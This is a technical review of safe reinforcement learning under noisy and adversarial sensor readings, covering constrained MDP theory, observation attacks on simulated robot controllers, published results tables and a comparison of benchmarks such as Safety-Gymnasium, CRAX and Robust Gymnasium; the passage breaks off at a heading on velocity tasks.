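# Benchmarking safe reinforcement learning under perturbed observations in simulated control tasks

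## What is safe reinforcement learning, and what does it mean to perturb its observations?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller takes actions in an environment, usually a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behavior to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning also counts unsafe events, and the controller must keep their total under a limit while getting as much reward as it can. A typical task is driving a robot car quickly around a track without running onto the verge.

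Researchers mostly compare these methods in simulators that give the controller exact readings. Real sensors drift, round off and fail, and the software that interprets them also makes mistakes. Perturbing the observations means deliberately giving the controller wrong readings, with errors that are either random or chosen to do damage, without changing how the simulated world behaves.

### States, policies and returns

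The *state*, $s$, is everything the simulator needs to compute what happens next. For a car, this includes position, heading and speed. The *observation* is the information the controller receives. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) describes a set of simulated robot tasks in which each robot observes the full state of its own body, so in the simpler tasks the state and observation are nearly the same until someone adds noise.

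A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that turns an observation into an action $a$, or into probabilities over actions. Here it is a neural network, often a small one. Gronauer's networks have two hidden layers of 64 units. The *reward* $r_t$ is the number the agent receives at step $t$. An *episode* is one run from a starting position until the task ends or time runs out, and the *return* is the sum of the episode's rewards.

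### The constrained problem

The usual formal frame is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, through a transition rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$. "Constrained" means that each step also carries a *cost* $c_t$, separate from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the CMDP the de facto standard and evaluate their algorithms on this problem:

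$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the episodes the policy might produce, and $d$ is the *cost threshold*, which a person chooses. In their tasks, a step costs 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so the total cost is the number of unsafe steps. They set $d = 25$ with episodes of 1,000 steps.

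Ray and colleagues argue against simply subtracting a penalty from the reward, because nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will give the safety level they want. Too small a penalty gives an unsafe policy, and too large a penalty may give one that learns nothing. With a threshold, the designer can specify what is acceptable in plain units. They also address the objection that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it gives a policy that does harm without breaking any counted rule. They reply that techniques for learning reward functions from human data can learn cost functions too. The objection matters less for a benchmark, since the cost function comes with the task.

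The constraint limits the average cost across episodes, so the cost of a single episode can be far above the limit. Suppose $d = 25$ and each episode lasts 500 steps. A car that stays inside its zone in nineteen episodes out of twenty, and spends the twentieth entirely outside it, has an average cost of $500/20 = 25$, which satisfies the constraint. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that their own guarantee also holds in expectation, and a single run may break it. Ray and colleagues mention stricter constraints on the probability that an episode's cost reaches a set level, on the average cost of the worst share of episodes, and on the expected cost in every state separately. The algorithms they compare use the plain average.

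There is a second ambiguity in "total cost". The formula above adds up costs at full weight. Much of the theory uses a *discounted* total instead,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later costs count for less. Discounting keeps infinite sums finite and makes learning more stable, but it changes what the threshold means. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 25 unsafe steps at the very start of a 500-step episode add up to about 22.2. The same 25 steps at the very end add up to about 0.19. The undiscounted count is 25 both times.

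Papers often mix discounted and undiscounted costs. Liu and colleagues state their constraint in discounted form but report cost per episode. Gronauer states the constraint without discounting but trains with a discount factor of 0.99. Both choices are valid, but a policy can satisfy a discounted constraint and still exceed the limit on the undiscounted episode cost reported in the results table. In the rest of this report, "cost" without a qualifier means the undiscounted episode total.

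### How training uses the cost

A *Lagrangian method* puts a price on cost and lets the price move. It searches for

$$\max_\theta \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\theta) - \lambda \,\big(J_c(\theta) - d\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy network, $J_r$ for its expected return, $J_c$ for its expected total cost and $\lambda$ for the price. Training runs a batch of episodes, nudges $\theta$ to increase the whole expression at the current price, then raises $\lambda$ if the average cost came out above $d$ and lowers it, never below zero, if the cost came out under. Suppose that cutting a corner earns 0.8 extra reward and costs one unsafe step. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the shortcut still nets 0.3, so training reinforces it. At $\lambda = 1$ it loses 0.2 and training discourages it. The price tends to overshoot, and Gronauer saw costs swing above and below the threshold, more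 strongly with some optimisers than with others. Liu and colleagues use a variant that sets $\lambda$ with a PID controller, a feedback rule from control engineering, to damp the swings.

*Constrained policy optimization* (CPO) works out its price afresh at every update. It belongs to the trust-region methods, which allow each update to move the policy only a short distance from the previous one, because the data from the old policy are a poor guide to a very different one. Inside that small region CPO replaces the return and the cost by simple local approximations and solves for the best step directly. In outline, it picks the change $\Delta$ in the network's weights that solves

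$$\max_\Delta \; g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c + b^\top \Delta \le d, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta,$$

where $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of return and cost, $H$ measures how far a change in the weights moves the policy's behaviour, and $\delta$ is the size of the region. The attraction is that the method tries to respect the threshold at every update, instead of waiting for a price to catch up. (Trust regions and Lagrangian prices are not rivals as such. TRPO-Lagrangian, a common baseline, uses both.)

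CPO's guarantee depends on how accurate its approximations are. In the 18 constrained tasks of Ray and colleagues, CPO exceeded the cost threshold by 59% as much as an algorithm that ignored cost, while two Lagrangian methods exceeded it by less than 3% as much. Gronauer got CPO to meet the threshold in most of his tasks by gradually reducing the random exploration in its actions during training. On his Circle task with the car, CPO earned 34% of an unconstrained algorithm's return, compared with 76% for TRPO-Lagrangian. The ranking therefore seems fairly stable between the two studies, but whether CPO counted as safe depended on how exploration was handled during training.

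Both methods use the cost only during training. The finished policy contains no cost penalty and no cost counter, so if its observations are wrong at test time, nothing in the network responds to the growing number of unsafe steps.

### The perturbed loop

Write $\tilde{s}$ for the altered observation. One step of a perturbed test then runs as follows.

1. The simulator holds the true state $s_t$.
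2. The perturbation turns $s_t$ into $\tilde{s}_t$, and the policy receives only $\tilde{s}_t$.
3. The policy chooses an action, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}_t)$.
4. The simulator applies $a_t$ to the true state and produces the next one, $s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$.
5. The simulator computes reward and cost from what truly happened.

Liu and colleagues use this set-up and stress that the perturbation does not change the original CMDP or its true states. The perturbation can be random noise or *adversarial*, meaning that someone chooses it, within a size limit, to make the policy do worse.

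In the Circle task in Bullet-Safety-Gym, for example, a car earns reward for driving fast and close to a large circle. Two parallel lines mark off a safe zone narrower than the circle, so the most rewarding route runs outside the zone for part of every lap. Liu and colleagues write the cost as $\mathbf{1}(|x| > x_{\text{lim}})$, which is 1 when the car's sideways position $x$ is beyond either line and 0 otherwise. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a separate benchmark, uses the same form in its Circle task. The example here uses $x_{\text{lim}} = 6$.

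Suppose the car is at $x = 6.02$ but its sensor reads 5.97. The car is 0.02 outside the line, but the reading places it 0.03 inside. A policy that has learned to steer back sharply only beyond 6 will keep steering gently. The simulator applies that steering to the car's true position, 6.02, so the car may well still be outside on the next step. The current step has a cost of 1 because 6.02 exceeds 6. Gronauer allows 25 such steps in an episode of 500, so this step uses a twenty-fifth of the budget.

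An experimenter who computed the cost from the reading would have wrongly recorded 0. Scoring the step as if the car had started at 5.97 with good sensors would be equally wrong, because the car's next position depends on its true position, 6.02. The opposite error matters less for safety. A car at 5.97 that reads 6.02 swerves inward unnecessarily, which incurs no cost but loses a little reward.

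The loop is easy to implement correctly. After each action, Safety Gym, a benchmark by Ray and colleagues, returns the next observation, the reward, a flag for the end of the episode, and a separate record that includes the cost. If a wrapper changes only the observation, the cost still reflects the simulator's true state.

### Sensors, motors and physics

Papers on "robust" reinforcement learning may address different problems, such as observation noise, action noise or changed dynamics. With *action noise*, the car reads 6.02 correctly and commands a sharp turn, but the steering applies a different angle. With *changed dynamics*, the reading and the steering are both correct, but the floor is more slippery than in training, so the same turn carries the car further out. Observation noise changes the input to $\pi$, action noise changes its output, and changed dynamics replace $p$.

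Observation noise can only act through the policy. A policy that ignored its input and always did the same thing would be immune to it, and the theoretical bounds of Liu and colleagues also reduce to no effect from observation noise in that case. A slippery floor would still affect how the car moved. Adding random jitter of a fixed size to the actions is therefore a poor substitute for sensor noise. A given sensor error has little effect where the policy would act much the same anyway, and a large effect where a small change in the reading flips the action. In the Circle task, such flips are likely to happen right at the line.

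### Why noise changes the best possible result

In general, no policy can match under noise the score achievable with exact sensors, so that score is not a reasonable standard for judging a policy whose sensors are noisy.

The policies in all three of these evaluations are *memoryless*, meaning they choose each action from the current observation alone. This is no handicap when the policy gets exact readings of the full state, because in a Markov problem the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next. Noise makes it a handicap, because a reading of 5.97 might come from a car at 5.92, 5.97 or 6.02, and the policy has to respond to all three in the same way. The problem is then *partially observed*, since the true state is hidden and the observation is only evidence about it.

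For a rough estimate of how much noise restricts the policy, suppose the sensor error is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.05$ and that, before the reading, every position near the line was equally likely. To keep the chance of truly being outside at 5%, or 25 steps in 500, the policy must keep its reading about $1.645 \times 0.05 \approx 0.08$ inside the line. With exact sensors, it could run at 5.99 without crossing the line, then use its 25 permitted steps outside wherever they earned the most reward. With noise, accidental crossings use up those steps.

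The general argument is short. Take any memoryless policy and feed it random noise $\eta$ drawn afresh at each step. Averaged over the noise, it behaves like

$$\pi_{\text{noisy}}(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\pi(a \mid s + \eta)\big],$$

which is an ordinary policy acting on the true state. Somebody with perfect sensors could reproduce it exactly by adding the noise themselves. So every combination of return and cost that is possible under noise was already possible without it, while the reverse is usually false. The best return available at a given $d$ can fall and cannot rise. The lowest achievable cost can rise, perhaps above $d$, and then no memoryless policy satisfies the constraint, whatever algorithm trained it.

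Testing is still well-defined under perturbed observations. When the policy and the perturbation are both fixed, the true state still evolves as a Markov process. For fixed deterministic perturbations, Liu and colleagues prove that the expected return and cost have well-defined values that standard methods can estimate. It is harder to know how good those values could have been.

An agent can recover some of the loss by remembering past readings. If the car is standing still and the errors are independent, averaging four readings halves the typical error. For a moving car, a filter can similarly reduce the error by combining past readings with a model of the motion. Averaging does not remove an error that stays the same from step to step, and an adversary has no reason to make its errors independent.

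When a policy's cost rises under noise, part of the rise may come from the algorithm and part from the worse information it receives. Comparing the policy only with its own score without noise doesn't separate the two. The best possible score under the noise is rarely known, but a policy trained with the same noise gives a lower bound on it, provided that policy meets the cost threshold. Liu and colleagues include a policy trained under random noise among their baselines, which makes this comparison possible for that kind of perturbation.

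## Why can a policy that is safe with exact sensors become unsafe with perturbed ones?

Noisy sensor readings give a policy less information, which alone can raise its cost. Liu and colleagues argue that safe reinforcement learning adds another problem. When breaking the safety rule earns more reward, the best policy uses its whole cost allowance, leaving no margin for a bad reading. The argument is sound under its assumptions, but their trained policies only partly fit it.

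### Tempting tasks

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ has the highest expected return $J_r$ of all policies whose expected discounted cost $J_c$ is at most the threshold $d$. Liu and colleagues call a policy *tempting* if it has a higher expected return than $\pi^*$, and they call a task tempting if at least one such policy exists.

In the Run task in Bullet-Safety-Gym, for example, a robot earns reward for the ground it covers towards a distant target and incurs cost at every step on which it exceeds a speed limit or strays outside two side lines. A car that speeds for the whole episode covers more ground than any car that keeps its cost under a small limit $d$.

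Every tempting policy breaks the constraint. A tempting policy earns more reward than $\pi^*$, and $\pi^*$ by definition earns the most reward of any policy within the threshold, so a tempting policy must exceed the threshold. One of the attacks below depends on this fact.

Whether a task is tempting depends on the threshold $d$ as well as on the simulator. If $d is high enough, the policy with the highest return overall stays within it, so an ordinary algorithm that ignores cost would be enough. Liu and colleagues leave such cases aside.

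### Why the best policy spends its whole allowance

In a tempting task, the discounted cost of the best policy is exactly $d$. To see why, suppose that $d = 5$ and that somebody claims to have a best policy with a cost of 3 and a return of 560. Some tempting policy has a cost of 45 and a return of 620. Before each episode, toss a weighted coin that lands heads one time in 21. On heads, run the tempting policy for the whole episode, and on tails run the cautious one. The expected cost is

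$$\tfrac{20}{21}\times 3 + \tfrac{1}{21}\times 45 = 5,$$

which the threshold permits, and the expected return is about 562.9. The mixture beats the supposed best policy, so that policy was not the best. The same trick works whenever any allowance is left over.

The mixture has to store the result of the coin toss until the episode ends, which a memoryless policy can't do. Liu and colleagues therefore prove the result for a larger class of policies, which also take as input a label drawn at the start of the episode. They add that most environments don't need this larger class, because some ordinary policy there will have a cost of exactly $d$. That reason seems insufficient, since a policy with a cost of exactly $d$ isn't necessarily the one with the highest return.

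Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove the result without the coin for problems with finitely many states and actions. They describe each policy by its *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares. Any blend of two occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some memoryless policy, so a single policy that randomises its actions can match the expected return and cost of choosing between two policies by coin flip.

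The theorem by Fan, Zhu and colleagues covers all memoryless policies, but a neural network of fixed size can represent only some of them. They caution that the result carries over to such a network only if it can represent policies at or near the optimum. The proof also covers only finite sets of states and actions, while those in robot tasks are continuous.

If a policy's expected cost is exactly $d$, any perturbation that raises it breaks the constraint. The result doesn't show that a given perturbation will raise the cost, since bad readings might instead make a car drive more cautiously. It also doesn't show how large the increase will be. With a limit of 5.0, a policy whose expected cost rises from 5.0 to 5.1 has broken the constraint, but few people would call it dangerous.

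### The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks

Write $\nu$ for a rule that turns the true state into a false reading no more than $\epsilon$ away, and $\pi \circ \nu$ for the policy acting on those readings. Liu and colleagues propose two attacks:

$$\nu_{\text{MC}} = \arg\max_{\nu} J_c(\pi \circ \nu), \qquad \nu_{\text{MR}} = \arg\max_{\nu} J_r(\pi \circ \nu).$$

The maximum-cost attack (MC) searches for the readings that make the policy incur the most cost, and the maximum-reward attack (MR) searches for those that make it earn the most reward. MR can make a policy unsafe because of temptation. If it raises the return of $\pi^*$ at all, the perturbed policy must exceed the cost threshold, because no policy within the threshold earns more than $\pi^*$. In the Run task, for example, a car whose speed reading is slightly too low would accelerate, cover more ground, earn more reward and break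 the speed limit.

The guarantee holds only if the attack raises the return and the attacked policy was already optimal. A policy that earns less than $\pi^*$ can gain some reward under attack and still be within $d$.

Liu and colleagues call an attack *effective* if it raises cost relative to clean evaluation and *stealthy* if it does not lower reward, reasoning that an operator who watches task performance would notice a drop. An effective attack need not break the constraint, since raising the cost from 0 to 1 is enough even when $d = 5$.

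Nobody can search over every possible rule $\nu$, so in practice the attacker picks one reading at a time:

$$\nu_{\text{MC}}(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde{s} \in B^{\epsilon}(s)} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

$B^{\epsilon}(s)$ is the set of readings within $\epsilon$ of the true state $s$. In the experiments, each coordinate of the observation can change by up to $\epsilon$. $Q_c$ is a *critic*, a second network that estimates the discounted future cost if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its usual policy. The maximum-reward attack uses a reward critic $Q_r$ instead. The search starts at the true state and uses the critic's gradient, traced back through the policy network, to find a reading that leads to a worse action. Each step changes the reading slightly and, if it has left $B^{\epsilon}(s)$, moves it back inside. The search takes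 up to 200 steps.

This shortcut weakens the attack. The critic's estimate assumes that the sensors return to normal after the current step, but the attack continues. The estimate also has errors. The costs Liu and colleagues measured are therefore a lower bound on the worst case. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) built an attack from recorded demonstrations alone, without the victim's networks. In 7 of 15 test conditions, it caused more cost than the attacks that used the victim's critics. The two critic-based attacks are still standard baselines, for instance in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

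### How much cost can a bounded error add?

Liu and colleagues also prove upper limits on the damage. These need a measure of how sharply the policy reacts to its input. Let $D_{\text{TV}}$ be the total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. The policy is *Lipschitz* with smoothness constant $L$ if

$$D_{\text{TV}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s'),\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big] \le L\,\lVert s' - s \rVert$$

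for any two states. A small $L$ means that a small change in the reading can only change the action probabilities a little.

Suppose first that the attacker falsifies the reading in a single state $s$ and then stops. Let $V_c(s)$ be the expected discounted cost from $s$ onwards with exact readings, and $\tilde{V}_c(s)$ the same quantity with that one false reading. Then

$$\tilde{V}_c(s) - V_c(s) \le 2L\epsilon \, C_m \, (p_s + \gamma H).$$

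$C_m$ is the largest possible cost of one step. $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the discounted sum of a cost of 1 at every step forever, so $H = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. $p_s$ is the highest probability, for any available action, of entering an unsafe state on the next step. The factor $2L\epsilon$ limits how much the false reading can change the action probabilities. The remaining factor, $C_m(p_s + \gamma H)$, is the largest cost that a changed action could lead to, with an unsafe next step occurring with probability $p_s$ and the maximum cost at every later step.

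For an attack that lasts the whole episode, on a policy that respects $d$ when its readings are exact, the bound becomes

$$J_c(\pi \circ \nu) \le d + 2L\epsilon \, C_m H \, (1 + 4\gamma H L\epsilon)\,(p_{\max} + \gamma H),$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the largest risk term of any state.

Take $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$, $C_m = 1$ and $p_{\max} = 0.1$. The part added to $d$ is

$$0.1 \times 100 \times (1 + 19.8) \times (0.1 + 99) \approx 20{,}600.$$

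But a policy that breaks the rule at every step forever has a discounted cost of $H = 100$, so the bound is about 200 times the maximum possible cost. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Liu and colleagues used in training, the same inputs give a bound of about 162,000, while the maximum possible cost is 200.

The bound can't certify a benchmark result. It is loose because it treats every changed action as the start of a permanent failure and adds up these failures over the episode. It is exact when $L$ or $\epsilon$ is zero, where it reduces to $d$, and Liu and colleagues call it tight for that reason, but it remains loose at the error sizes anyone tests. With the other inputs unchanged, $L\epsilon$ would have to fall from 0.05 to about 0.0025 before the added part dropped below 100, and to about 0.00023 before it dropped below 5. An experimenter would also need a value of $L$ that holds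 across the whole state space. A deterministic policy has no finite $L$ unless it ignores its input, because two different deterministic actions are at distance 1 however close the readings are.

The bound is still of some use in guiding design. $L$ and $\epsilon$ appear only as a product, so halving a policy's sensitivity improves the guarantee as much as halving the sensor error. Liu and colleagues also read the risk term as a reason to keep away from unsafe states, which is sensible, but the formula barely supports it. In the one-step bound with the numbers above, lowering $p_s$ from 1 to 0 only reduces the limit from 10.0 to 9.9, because almost all of the limit comes from the disaster assumed to follow.

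### What happened to ordinary policies

The experiments are better evidence. Liu and colleagues trained robots with exact sensors on six tasks, using PPO-Lagrangian, a Lagrangian version of the common algorithm PPO. They used five training seeds per task and tested each policy for 50 episodes under each attack, with the same policy weights and simulator seeds throughout. The mean results per episode are below, and "random" means uniform noise of the same maximum size.

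| Task | $\epsilon$ | Steps | Clean reward | Clean cost | Random cost | MC reward | MC cost | MR reward | MR cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 | 200 | 561 | 0.16 | 16.7 | 625 | 184.0 | 625 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0.025 | 100 | 346 | 0.00 | 20.5 | 340 | 79.0 | 359 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 0.025 | 200 | 703 | 1.30 | 2.2 | 693 | 65.6 | 714 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 | 300 | 447 | 1.32 | 29.6 | 248 | 38.6 | 296 | 89.2 |
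| Drone-Circle | 0.025 | 300 | 707 | 4.55 | 14.3 | 153 | 24.1 | 122 | 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.025 | 300 | 187 | 4.47 | 4.9 | 186 | 67.4 | 232 | 80.6 |

Car-Run is the starkest case. An observation error of at most 0.05 in each coordinate raised a policy's cost from almost zero to 184 in a 200-step episode, while its reward rose from 561 to 625. An operator who watched only the reward would have thought the policy was performing better.

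Both attacks raised mean cost well above the threshold of 5 on every task. Random noise did so on four of the six, so these policies did not need an adversary to become unsafe. (On their project page, Liu and colleagues describe the Car-Circle car as performing well under random noise. The animation may show a lucky episode, because the mean cost in the paper is nearly six times the threshold.)

The explanation by temptation fits the three Run tasks and Ant-Circle, where the maximum-reward attack raised both reward and cost. When Liu and colleagues instead chose readings to *minimise* reward on these four tasks, mean cost stayed below the threshold, which also supports this explanation. But on Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the maximum-reward attack cut reward by a third and by more than four fifths respectively, and cost still rose. The theorem doesn't apply there because the attack failed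 to raise reward. The policies probably lost control of the car and drone, which then left the safe zone.

The table also confirms that the maximum-cost attack does not always maximize cost. It caused clearly less cost than the maximum-reward attack on Ant-Run, Car-Circle and Ant-Circle, and gaps that large would be unlikely if it had found the true maximum.

### Were these policies on the boundary at all?

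Liu and colleagues trained policies on all six tasks with a cost limit of $d = 5$. If the policies had been optimal, their costs without perturbations would have been close to 5. The costs were 4.55 on Drone-Circle and 4.47 on Ant-Circle, but on the other four tasks they ranged from zero to about a quarter of the limit. Discounting can't explain these low costs, because a discounted cost is never larger than the undiscounted total. The boundary result therefore does not describe most of the policies in the experiment meant to support it.

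The attack results also don't support the idea that policies become fragile because they have used up their allowance. Under the maximum-reward attack, the Drone-Circle and Ant-Circle policies, which had used the most, incurred costs equal to 7% and 27% of the steps in an episode. For the Car-Run and Drone-Run policies, which had used almost none, the costs were 92% and 79%. However, the tasks differ in too many ways for this comparison to be a clean test.

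In practice, policies may commonly leave part of their cost allowance unused. Fan, Zhu and colleagues observe that standard gradient methods often settle strictly inside the constraint, although theory puts the optimum on its edge. However, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that the cost of PPO-Lagrangian settled close to the threshold in *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks. The boundary argument describes policies like those better than it describes policies with unused allowance.

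A likelier explanation for Car-Run is that the car was far from the cost threshold but close to the speed limit. Return in the Run task is roughly the distance covered, so an 11% higher return means the attacked car drove about 11% faster. If speeding accounts for the cost, as the higher return suggests, the car was already driving within about 10% of the limit without the attack. A small increase in speed is then enough to take it from no cost in an entire episode to a cost at almost every step.

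Training may have left part of the cost allowance unused because using it would have added little reward. The attacked car gained 64 in reward over 184 units of cost, or about 0.35 per unit. At that rate, using the remaining 4.84 units of the allowance would have added about 1.7 to the reward of 561.

Three other safe algorithms, also trained with exact sensors, provide a rough check on Car-Run. All of them had clean costs below 0.5. SAC-Lagrangian in its fastest setting had a clean reward of 545, and its cost rose to 168 under the maximum-cost attack. Its three slower settings had rewards from 435 to 521, and their costs rose to between 42 and 90. FOCOPS had a reward of 509 and a cost of 27 under the attack. Faster policies mostly fared worse, as expected if running close to the speed limit makes a policy more vulnerable. CVPO was the exception, with a reward of 530 and a cost of only 23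 under the attack. The attacks also relied on separately trained critics, so some of these differences may reflect the quality of the critics.

Directly measuring how close the robot comes to breaking each rule would be more convincing and would take little extra work. During clean evaluation, an experimenter can log, for example, the robot's speed as a fraction of the limit. A car could have a clean cost of 0.16 whether it drives at 98% of the limit or at half of it, but sensor errors are a much bigger problem at the higher speed.

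## Which simulated benchmarks are used, and where do they mislead?

Liu and colleagues ran their attacks in a single simulator, Bullet-Safety-Gym. Researchers can now choose among several simulators, and the choice can change which algorithm looks safest.

Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019, has three robots (a point, a car and the four-legged Doggo) and three tasks: moving to a series of goals, pushing a box to them, and pressing a series of buttons. It depends on mujoco-py, a Python interface to the MuJoCo physics engine that has had no updates or support since 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* gives this as a reason for rebuilding the suite on MuJoCo itself. The rebuilt version adds a racecar, an ant and further tasks, such as Velocity, in which a legged robot earns reward for moving fast but must respect a speed limit. The newer suite's obstacles include hazard zones that a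 robot is penalized for entering, solid pillars, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins.

Bullet-Safety-Gym runs on a different physics engine, PyBullet. Besides Circle and Run, it has a Reach task. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses this task with a car, which must get to a goal in a room with eight puddles and a box that moves in a circle. Each step in contact with a puddle or the box incurs a cost of 1.

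Another suite, safe-control-gym, lets the user inject disturbances into a robot's inputs, states and inertial properties, according to *Safety-Gymnasium*. Disturbing a "state" could mean falsifying the reading or moving the robot. Only a false reading is an observation perturbation, so an evaluator should check what each setting does.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that runs entirely on a graphics processor. On three tasks, its peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full evaluation takes two weeks on one processor and would take nearly a year in Safety-Gymnasium. The speed matters here because training under several kinds and sizes of noise multiplies the number of runs. CRAX has eight tasks, including Humanoid Height (walking under a low ceiling), Walker Pathway (stepping between hazard zones) and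 Spider Lift (walking with some feet off the ground). Each task has three difficulty levels, so that current methods would neither solve the benchmark immediately nor fail at it completely.

The description of CRAX mentions no option for observation noise, so a user would have to write a wrapper. The wrapper should be written in JAX, the numerical library CRAX uses, or it will slow down the rest of the loop.

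Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built observation noise into their benchmark suite, *Robust Gymnasium*. They complain that researchers often test robust algorithms in one-off environments that may be fitted to the algorithm being proposed. The suite has over sixty tasks, nine of them with safety constraints. A module called the observation disruptor sits between the simulator and the policy. The user can choose Gaussian, uniform or adversarial perturbations, set how often they occur, and apply them during training or only in testing. The module can also corrupt the reward the algorithm receives. Two other modules disturb the actions and, in some tasks, the physics.

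| Benchmark | Robots | Observations | Cost | End of episode | Observation noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Point, car, Doggo | Body sensors and lidar | 1 per unsafe step | 1,000 steps | Wrapper |
| Safety-Gymnasium | The same three, racecar, ant | Numbers or camera images | Touching obstacles, entering hazards, leaving a safe zone, speeding | 1,000 steps in its racing task | Wrapper |
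| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Car, drone, ant and others | The robot's own state; 57 numbers in Car-Reach | 1 per unsafe step | 500 steps in Car-Reach | Wrapper |
| Robust-Gymnasium, safety tasks | MuJoCo models such as Ant, Hopper and Walker2d | The robot's state | Speeding or falling, for example | Not stated | Built in |
| CRAX | Eight, from a point to a humanoid | Body state, with lidar and compass for some robots, or camera images | Varies by task; some costs grow with the depth of the violation | 200 to 2,000 steps, or a fall | Wrapper |

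### Robust-Gymnasium's test of safe algorithms

Gu and colleagues tested two safe reinforcement learning algorithms, CRPO and PCRPO, under observation noise. At each update, CRPO checks the estimated cost and then takes a step to either raise reward or lower cost. PCRPO, a later variant, balances the two aims. They trained both algorithms on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, using three seeds and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the observations.

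Both algorithms earned less reward under noise. The results are plotted as curves, and the discussion doesn't quantify the drop or mention the cost. The drop in reward is unsurprising and doesn't show whether the policies stayed within their cost threshold. The noise was also present throughout training, so the experiment can't show what happens when a policy trained with exact sensors gets faulty readings. The results of Liu and colleagues are much more useful for numbers on cost.

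Two further experiments on the same robot added noise of 0.15 or 0.3 to the actions or to the cost signal. CRPO degraded quickly. PCRPO held up better and scored higher with disturbance than without, though with three seeds that could be chance. Neither result carries over to sensor noise. A corrupted cost signal changes what the algorithm learns about safety, but the policy still receives the true state.

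Anyone repeating these experiments should check the noise setting in the code. Gu and colleagues call the second parameter of their Gaussian a variance where they define it and a standard deviation where they report experiments. If 0.3 is the variance, the standard deviation is about 0.55, nearly twice as large as if 0.3 is the standard deviation.

### CRAX's comparison of seven safe algorithms

Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe algorithms and ordinary PPO, all with exact sensors. They trained each on eight tasks at three levels for 500 million steps, with ten seeds and a cost limit of $d = 25$. A policy counted as safe if its average cost was below this limit, and the safe policy with the highest reward ranked first on that task.

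| Algorithm | Treatment of cost | Wins (of 24) | Safe (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Penalty that grows while cost exceeds $d$ | 8 | 17 |
| FOCOPS | Constrained update that moves the policy only a short way | 6 | 20 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and lowering cost | 3 | 14 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Moving price | 2 | 23 |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 2 | 3 |
| PPO-PID | Moving price with a PID controller | 1 | 19 |
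| PPO-Cost | Fixed penalty | 1 | 12 |
| PPO-Sauté | Remaining allowance added to the observation | 1 | 6 |

No algorithm dominated. P3O won most often but exceeded the threshold on seven of the 24 tasks. PPO-Lagrangian was almost always safe but rarely best. FOCOPS did well at navigation and reaching but hardly learned to walk. On the easiest level of Spider Lift it earned 0.4, against 15.5 for PPO-Lagrangian. FOCOPS would therefore look much better on a benchmark made up mostly of navigation tasks than on one made up of walking tasks.

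However, counting wins exaggerates small differences. On the easiest Point Goal task, FOCOPS had the highest reward of any algorithm, 37.2, with an average cost of 25.1, but the win went to PPO-Lagrangian, with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. The 0.2 difference in cost decided the win, and sensor noise could easily change an average by more than that.

### Tasks where the constraint does not bind

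PPO, which ignores cost, won two tasks in this comparison, earning 5,230 on the easiest level of Humanoid Height at a cost of 20.2 and 10,434 on the middle level of Walker Pathway at a cost of 21.8. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that the threshold is not binding on the easiest level of either task. These tasks don't seem to be "tempting", as Liu and colleagues use the term, at $d = 25$.

PPO is a weak test of that, though, because it may not have found the behaviour that earns more reward at a higher cost. SAC, which also ignores cost, exceeded 25 on the easiest level of Humanoid Height.

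Noise makes this pitfall worse. When cost stays below $d$ throughout training, a Lagrangian method's multiplier stays at or near zero, and the method trains much like ordinary PPO. Noise at test time may then push the cost above $d$, but the differences between algorithms would have little to do with how they handle constraints. An evaluator can first train two or more unconstrained algorithms and keep the task only if at least one of them exceeds $d$ and gets more reward than the safe algorithms. If none does, a harder level may help. PPO's cost rose to 52.1 on the middle level of Humanoid Height and 36.7 on the hardest level of Walker Pathway, and both times PPO got more reward than any safe policy.

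### Velocity tasks

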